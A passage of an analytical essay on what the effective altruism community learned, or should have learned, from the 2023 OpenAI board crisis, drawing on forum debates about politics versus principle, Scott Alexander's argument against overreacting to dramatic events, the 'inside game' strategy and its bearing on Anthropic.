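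## What lessons the community drew, and whether it should have drawn any

Besides suggesting that EA had played "a pretty weak hand", Wei Dai wrote on the EA Forum soon after the firing that the movement seemed to have tried to "play politics" with Altman and OpenAI. By his account, effective altruists had given Altman money and credibility before they had good grounds to trust him, and had mostly avoided criticising him. Toner had even apologised for some mild criticism in an academic paper. The directors had then fired Altman without warning or a chance to defend himself.

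Dai did not know whether effective altruists should now play politics better, or play less of it and be more principled. He also considered a mixture, usually sticking to their principles but playing politics better when they had to. He regretted that the insiders who could best answer the question had chosen, or promised, not to talk.

### Better politics or firmer principles

The case for better politics is that the directors lost through mistakes that had little to do with whether they were right. They had evidence against Altman, but they had not secured a willing successor or prepared an explanation, and they had left board seats empty. Anyone who joins the board of a company worth $86 billion should expect that people may fight over it, and a more experienced group could have avoided many of these mistakes without deceiving anybody.

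In another discussion, Dai suggested putting outside pressure on OpenAI and Altman by trying to make them "toxic to invest in or do business with", so that other AI companies would have a reason to improve their governance. He thought treating Altman as an acceptable businessman would teach those companies the wrong lesson, but he also warned against focusing so much on OpenAI that people forgot the others. Another forum commenter said EA already seemed to be at war with Altman, and feared that the industry might respond by cutting ties with anyone concerned about AI safety. Someone replied that war was sometimes appropriate, because being nice to the industry might gain nothing. Altman's investors had backed him while his board was calling him dishonest, so I doubt effective altruists' disapproval would have worried them much.

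The case for principle appears most plainly in the comments on *What just happened*, a LessWrong retrospective on AI alignment, though the commenters were discussing the field's whole strategy rather than the firing. One of them thought a five-year-old could answer most of the hard ethical questions about AI. In this commenter's view, people should tell the truth, not hide their views for strategic reasons, and not found companies that make AI more capable. As evidence, the commenter said that clever plans in EA and AI safety had not done better than doing the obvious right thing.

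Somebody else objected that people can twist principles as easily as calculations. Everyone in a group may agree that integrity matters, but some will think it only forbids lying and others that it requires giving people an accurate impression of all the important facts. The directors' secrecy before the vote might be acceptable under the first reading but not the second. Another commenter answered that a community's rules are at least hard to change once it has settled on them, whereas someone who weighs the consequences afresh each time can always find a reason to join the AGI company.

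Dai's two main options, honesty and political skill, would have led to much the same conduct after the vote, since either way the board would have explained itself to the staff. The options conflict over the days before the vote, when fairness required giving Altman a hearing but winning probably required surprising him. The directors surprised him and then explained almost nothing, so they got little of the benefit of either approach.

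A reply in the same thread suggested a way to combine the two. Effective altruists could have supported Altman only on the public condition that they, including any who were directors, remained free to criticise OpenAI, and then criticised it often enough that nobody forgot this. It would then have been much harder to treat Toner's paper as disloyalty. OpenAI might have refused, but its refusal would have been useful to know about in 2017. The reply also suggested not backing Altman at all, which would have left effective altruists free to push for regulation from outside.

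### What a weak hand excuses

Gwern had agreed that the directors' position was weak, because their power came from Altman in the first place. Altman had given them an unusual amount of it. He could have covered Open Philanthropy's $30 million himself, in Gwern's view, and he had turned down equity that several partners wanted him to hold. Mozilla and Hershey also have nonprofit owners, but without such onerous terms, so Altman had promised more than nonprofit ownership required.

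Gwern also noted that in 2018 and 2019 OpenAI was running out of cash, and its most impressive research had no commercial value. A prediction that it would be worth over $90 billion within a few years would have sounded absurd. Generous promises about a fortune that nobody expects are easy to make, and the people who hear them have little reason to suspect a trick.

This is a good defence of the directors' early trust in Altman, but a much weaker defence of how they acted once they had stopped trusting him, because people in a weak position can still make bad decisions. Another lesson from it is that a founder who hands out power may want it back when it becomes valuable.

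According to the reply to Gwern, which took up that lesson, effective altruists should have asked why Altman had given them power. Perhaps he wanted to be constrained because he did not trust his future self. Or perhaps being close to EA had improved his standing at the time, in which case his support would last only as long as EA's approval helped him. The directors could have looked for evidence of which motive he had and prepared accordingly.

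Another commenter suggested that Altman had come to think EA was a deeply flawed movement. This commenter thought self-interest was the main explanation, but agreed about the flaws, and complained that effective altruists tended either to "suck up to OpenAI or condemn them" and seldom engaged with the details of its technical plans for safety. That criticism applies whatever Altman's motives were, and it is one of the few lessons in the thread that people who aren't board members could act on.

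### Alexander's argument against learning too much

Two months after the firing, Scott Alexander questioned whether the community should draw lessons from it. In *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, he argues that a sensible person should already have a rough idea of how often disasters happen, so one more should not change that estimate much.

His first example is whether Covid escaped from a laboratory. Suppose you give equal odds to two theories, one putting the chance that a lab leak causes a pandemic in any decade at 33% and the other at 10%. Your overall estimate is then about 21%. If you learn that Covid was a lab leak, you should become about 76% confident in the 33% theory, which raises your estimate for the next decade to about 27.5%. If you learn that it wasn't, your estimate falls to about 20%. Anyone who would ban dangerous research at 27.5% should probably also ban it at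 20%, so the answer matters less than people in the public debate suggest.

He applies the same reasoning to terrorism. A government that had studied the history of attacks before September 2001 would have expected an enormous one every fifty years or so and prepared for it. When it came, the government could have kept to its plan. Instead, America was surprised, and so made the opposite mistake of seeing terrorists everywhere and invading Iraq.

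Alexander calls FTX the biggest disaster the movement had faced and the OpenAI crisis the second biggest. He thinks effective altruists took the advice they heard after FTX very seriously, and then heard the opposite a year later:

| Advice after FTX | Advice after OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Call out a deceptive chief executive quickly, even without conclusive proof | Don't accuse a chief executive of deception without conclusive proof |
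| Companies need strong boards | Boards can be too strong, and should be careful not to rock the boat |
| In a scandal, stay quiet until a good lawyer tells you to speak | Give your side of the story immediately |
| Do what is morally right instead of making elaborate calculations | Play corporate politics well or you will lose |

He accepts that the movement "screwed up both times". But people learn how much suspicion justifies an accusation by looking at many cases. If they react as strongly as possible to each one, they will swing back and forth between opposite errors.

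bern (2024) copied this part of the essay to the EA Forum on 18 January. One reader downvoted the post, calling the passage "an annoying strawman" of the criticisms EA had faced and its attitude to criticism counterproductive. The same reader thought the rest of the essay was much better and agreed with its general point.

I think this objection is largely right, because most of the contradictions disappear when the advice is stated more carefully. How much proof you need depends on what you plan to do with it. A charity risks little by turning down a donor it suspects of dishonesty, but a board that publicly accuses its chief executive must be ready to defend the accusation. Bankman-Fried faced criminal charges and the directors faced a staff revolt, so they needed different advice about staying silent. Critics in the EA Forum threads mostly thought the board had used its power badly, and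 did not typically complain that boards can be too strong.

The conflict between principle and politics is harder to dismiss. After FTX, effective altruists heard that they should not do questionable things for a good outcome. The directors could reasonably have thought ambushing Altman was both questionable and the only way to remove him. More careful wording does not resolve that conflict, and neither does Alexander's advice to study more cases, since boards usually keep the details of such fights private.

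### When one event should change your mind

Alexander lists several exceptions to his rule. An event can expose a flaw in a person's model of the world, and some events show how something works. For example, someone whose spouse cheats at the first opportunity should not wait for more instances before drawing a conclusion.

The OpenAI crisis seems to fit these exceptions in one respect. Many people had assumed that a board with the legal power to fire Altman could get rid of him. Suppose somebody was 80% confident in that theory and thought that, if it was true, a firing would last nine times out of ten. On the rival theory, the staff and Microsoft held the real power, and a firing would last only one time in five. When Altman returned, this person's confidence in the rival theory should have risen from 20% to about 67%. I invented these numbers, as Alexander did his, but they show why his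 lab-leak example produces such a small change. His two theories make fairly similar predictions about any one decade, while these two make very different predictions about what happens when a board fires a popular founder.

Other possible lessons deserve much less weight. Two people with ties to EA handling a crisis badly is weak evidence about effective altruists in general, just as a single case of sexual harassment, another of Alexander's examples, is weak evidence about a community of 10,000 people. But he also says he would change some of his beliefs if a very unlikely kind of mass shooting happened twice in a row. The FTX and OpenAI disasters were different, but they happened within about a year of each other, and both involved people close to EA gaining influence over very large organisations. Even on his view, effective altruists had some reason to look for a shared cause.

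A reader of Alexander's essay pointed out that people who have never thought about a risk can reasonably learn a lot from a dramatic example. Insiders may have known all about abuse in Hollywood before the allegations against the producer Harvey Weinstein, but most of the public did not. Most effective altruists were in a similar position with corporate boards.

Alexander also thinks dramatic events help people act together even when they learn nothing new, because everyone can suddenly see that others share their concern. The later dispute over working with AI companies seems to be partly an example of this, since at least one critic had been making the same argument since 2018.

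The effort the lessons deserve also depends on how much damage the episode did. Alexander's essay *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, which Pablo (2023) shared on the EA Forum, called the movement's mistakes over FTX and OpenAI "comparatively minor" beside the roughly 200,000 lives it had saved. The commenter elifland replied that many leading effective altruists could not accept this on their own premises, because they cared most about the risk of human extinction. Saving 200,000 lives is worth about as much as reducing that risk by 0.0025 percentage points if only people alive today count, and by much less if future generations count too. The firing could easily have changed the risk by more than that, though elifland was not sure in which direction.

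Elifland was also puzzled that Alexander had listed EA's seats on OpenAI's board among its accomplishments and later seemed to treat the same affair as a mistake. Ben_West, another commenter, defended the essay as an attempt to persuade outsiders on their own terms. That is a fair defence of its purpose, but it doesn't excuse people who believe AI might kill everyone from examining what happened at OpenAI.

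### The dispute over the inside game

The most direct argument about strategy took place in 2024 in the LessWrong thread *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*. Fowler attacked the people behind the 2017 grant, and the discussion soon widened to the "inside game", the strategy of reducing AI risk by gaining influence within AI companies through staff, money or board seats.

One commenter called the strategy "really bad" and said it had failed in predictable ways, because AI companies had strong incentives to put profit before safety and people who worked with them acquired conflicts of interest. The commenter thought the strategy had also "deeply eroded trust in community leadership", and that many of those involved should lose their jobs. The commenter added that it would be hard to find someone to argue the other side in public, because most people who disagreed had promised confidentiality or did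 not want to say anything bad about companies such as Anthropic.

Another commenter disagreed and offered to debate. This person still thought trying the inside game looked "pretty good" after everything that had happened, though some of the people and money might have been better used elsewhere. Someone else thought the partnership with OpenAI had probably done more harm than good but had looked like a great idea beforehand. Ebenezer Dukakis could not see how anyone would make AI safe without some sort of inside game, since the companies are building it.

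Dai criticised how people had played the game more than the decision to play it. He thought they had played it "terribly", and that having an effective altruist on the board had misled people about how public-spirited OpenAI was likely to be. This is a serious harm, and it would have existed even if the directors had won in November 2023, since people had already chosen jobs at OpenAI because they trusted its board.

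The firing is weaker evidence against trying to influence AI labs from within than the critics sometimes imply. A board seat gives a very different kind of influence from a job on a safety team, and the failure of one doesn't show that the other is useless. The confidentiality agreements make the evidence worse on both sides, because insiders can't describe the disasters they prevented or the occasions when they gave way.

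The comments on *What just happened* give a better reason for caution. *What just happened* argued that people who wanted to make AI safer had mostly ended up making it more powerful. Dai objected that it was too easy on MIRI, which had once planned to build a superintelligent AI itself with a small team. The author replied that MIRI's plan at least "failed gracefully", because its first step was theoretical research that would do little harm if the rest never happened. By that standard, the partnership with OpenAI was risky, because when it stopped working, OpenAI kept the money and staff it had attracted and the movement lost its influence.

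Others doubted that anyone had made an avoidable mistake. One commenter thought that making AI more capable had simply been much easier than making it safe, and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to lead some people to race towards it. If so, no strategy may have worked much better. That would excuse the people who chose the inside game in 2017, but not anyone who chooses it now, knowing what happened.

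*Let's have more partial insiders*, also on LessWrong, recommends working closely with AI companies without becoming an employee. It urges outsiders to keep criticising the companies, and claims that people overestimate how much access they would lose by doing so openly. Toner's experience suggests some caution about that claim, since a few critical pages led OpenAI's leaders to discuss removing her. But she was a director, with duties to the company and a vote that Altman had reason to fear. An outside researcher would be less threatening and have much less to lose.

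### Smaller lessons from March 2024

When Altman rejoined the board, some effective altruists drew more modest conclusions in the EA Forum thread about the news. One commenter thought the movement was bad at explaining what it is. Many people, the commenter said, now wrongly remembered the firing as an attempted coup by effective altruists acting on far-fetched calculations about the distant future. The commenter called this a big own goal and thought it avoidable. The commenter seems right about the misunderstanding, but better publicity for EA could have done only a limited amount to prevent it while the directors were saying almost nothing.

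The same commenter worried that people who did good work at OpenAI, such as Joshua Achiam, seemed to dislike EA so much, and thought the AI safety community could have done more to avoid alienating them. This may be the most practical lesson anyone proposed, because the employees decided the outcome of the crisis, and directors tied to a movement the staff disliked were badly placed to ask for their trust.

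The commenter also noticed that people's diagnoses depended on what they already believed about AI. Someone who expects AGI soon and thinks it could kill everyone will say the mistake was helping OpenAI at all. Skeptics will say it was letting AI dominate EA, so that a quarrel at one company harmed people who work on malaria.

The commenter who doubted that anything had clearly gone wrong added that nobody knew what would have happened otherwise or could describe what success would have looked like. The commenter also cautioned against learning too much from one famous event. Alexander made the same argument, and it is reasonable about the grant and the board seat. It is less convincing about the firing, because the directors set out to remove Altman and he was back within five days.

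### What changed in practice

No EA organisation appears to have published a formal post-mortem of the crisis. The closest thing to one is the summary of the WilmerHale review, which OpenAI commissioned and which did not examine EA's part. OpenAI was not an EA organisation, so no EA body was clearly responsible for investigating. Open Philanthropy planned a review of its own partnership with OpenAI but has apparently never published it. Forum users did most of the public analysis, without access to the people or documents they needed.

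Any change in the policies of funders or careers advisers is also hard to trace to the firing. OpenAI gave them other reasons for doubt in 2024, including its agreements with departing staff, so those who became more wary that year may not have been reacting to the board crisis. Forum users have asked whether careers advice that recommends jobs at AI companies also improves those companies' reputations, much as Hoffman had argued about the grant.

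Some in the community still try to influence OpenAI from within. Christiano's disclaimer on joining the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026 resembles the suggestion in Dai's thread that effective altruists should work with OpenAI only if they remain free to criticise it. The disclaimer may be a sign that someone learned from 2017, though Christiano did not present it as a lesson from the firing.

The wider AI safety community seems to have divided over whether anyone should be racing to build superintelligence. A post by the physicist Max Tegmark, quoted in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, describes one camp that wants its own company or country to get there first and safely, and another that opposes the race altogether. Some people don't fit neatly into either camp because they work from the inside to slow a company down. But the division helps to explain why people could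 not agree on what the firing showed, since the second camp believed that even a better board at OpenAI would have been overseeing something nobody should build.

Doubts about the whole approach have lasted. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj wonders whether being right about AI's importance led the EA movement to help build it. The post appeared after the heads of most leading AI companies called for slower development. Henryaj thinks there is "no way back" from the race, and would prefer an international agreement to slow or pause it.

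### Whether the lessons apply to Anthropic

In March 2024, someone asked what had gone wrong with EA's involvement in OpenAI. They thought it was probably too late to help OpenAI, but perhaps not Anthropic. Anthropic is the obvious place to apply the lessons, since Alexander had listed helping to found it and keeping majority control of it among EA's accomplishments. elifland answered that many people in AI safety would dispute whether Anthropic's existence was an accomplishment.

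Commenters have since compared OpenAI with Anthropic, mostly by asking whether Anthropic deserves trust. One LessWrong user thought that people who care about safety tend to join whichever company has the best reputation for it, which used to be OpenAI and was now Anthropic. In Fowler's thread, Ebenezer Dukakis blamed OpenAI's problems mainly on "evaporative cooling", in which the employees most worried about safety leave and those who remain care less about it. He was fairly comfortable with Anthropic as long as it showed no sign of this.

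One commenter on *What just happened* defended Anthropic as a leading AI company that was deeply worried about AI taking over and would probably support a pause. The commenter also thought Anthropic had done more good safety research than whichever company would otherwise have been in its position. Another warned of circular reasoning, in which people who trust their own judgement can come to treat their own success as an improvement to the world, and then find reasons not to stop.

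The firing also raises the question of whether Anthropic's directors could remove their chief executive and keep the company together if they stopped believing him. One commenter in Dai's thread inferred, from how Anthropic's founders described their own public benefit corporation, that they considered OpenAI's structure "a terrible idea". But a different legal structure would not by itself solve the problem that defeated OpenAI's board. Anthropic's employees, like OpenAI's, could be loyal to their chief executive, hold valuable shares and have other companies eager to hire them. The directors would need to know beforehand whether staff would accept their decision. They could start by telling employees what sort of conduct would lead the board to fire him, while relations are still good.
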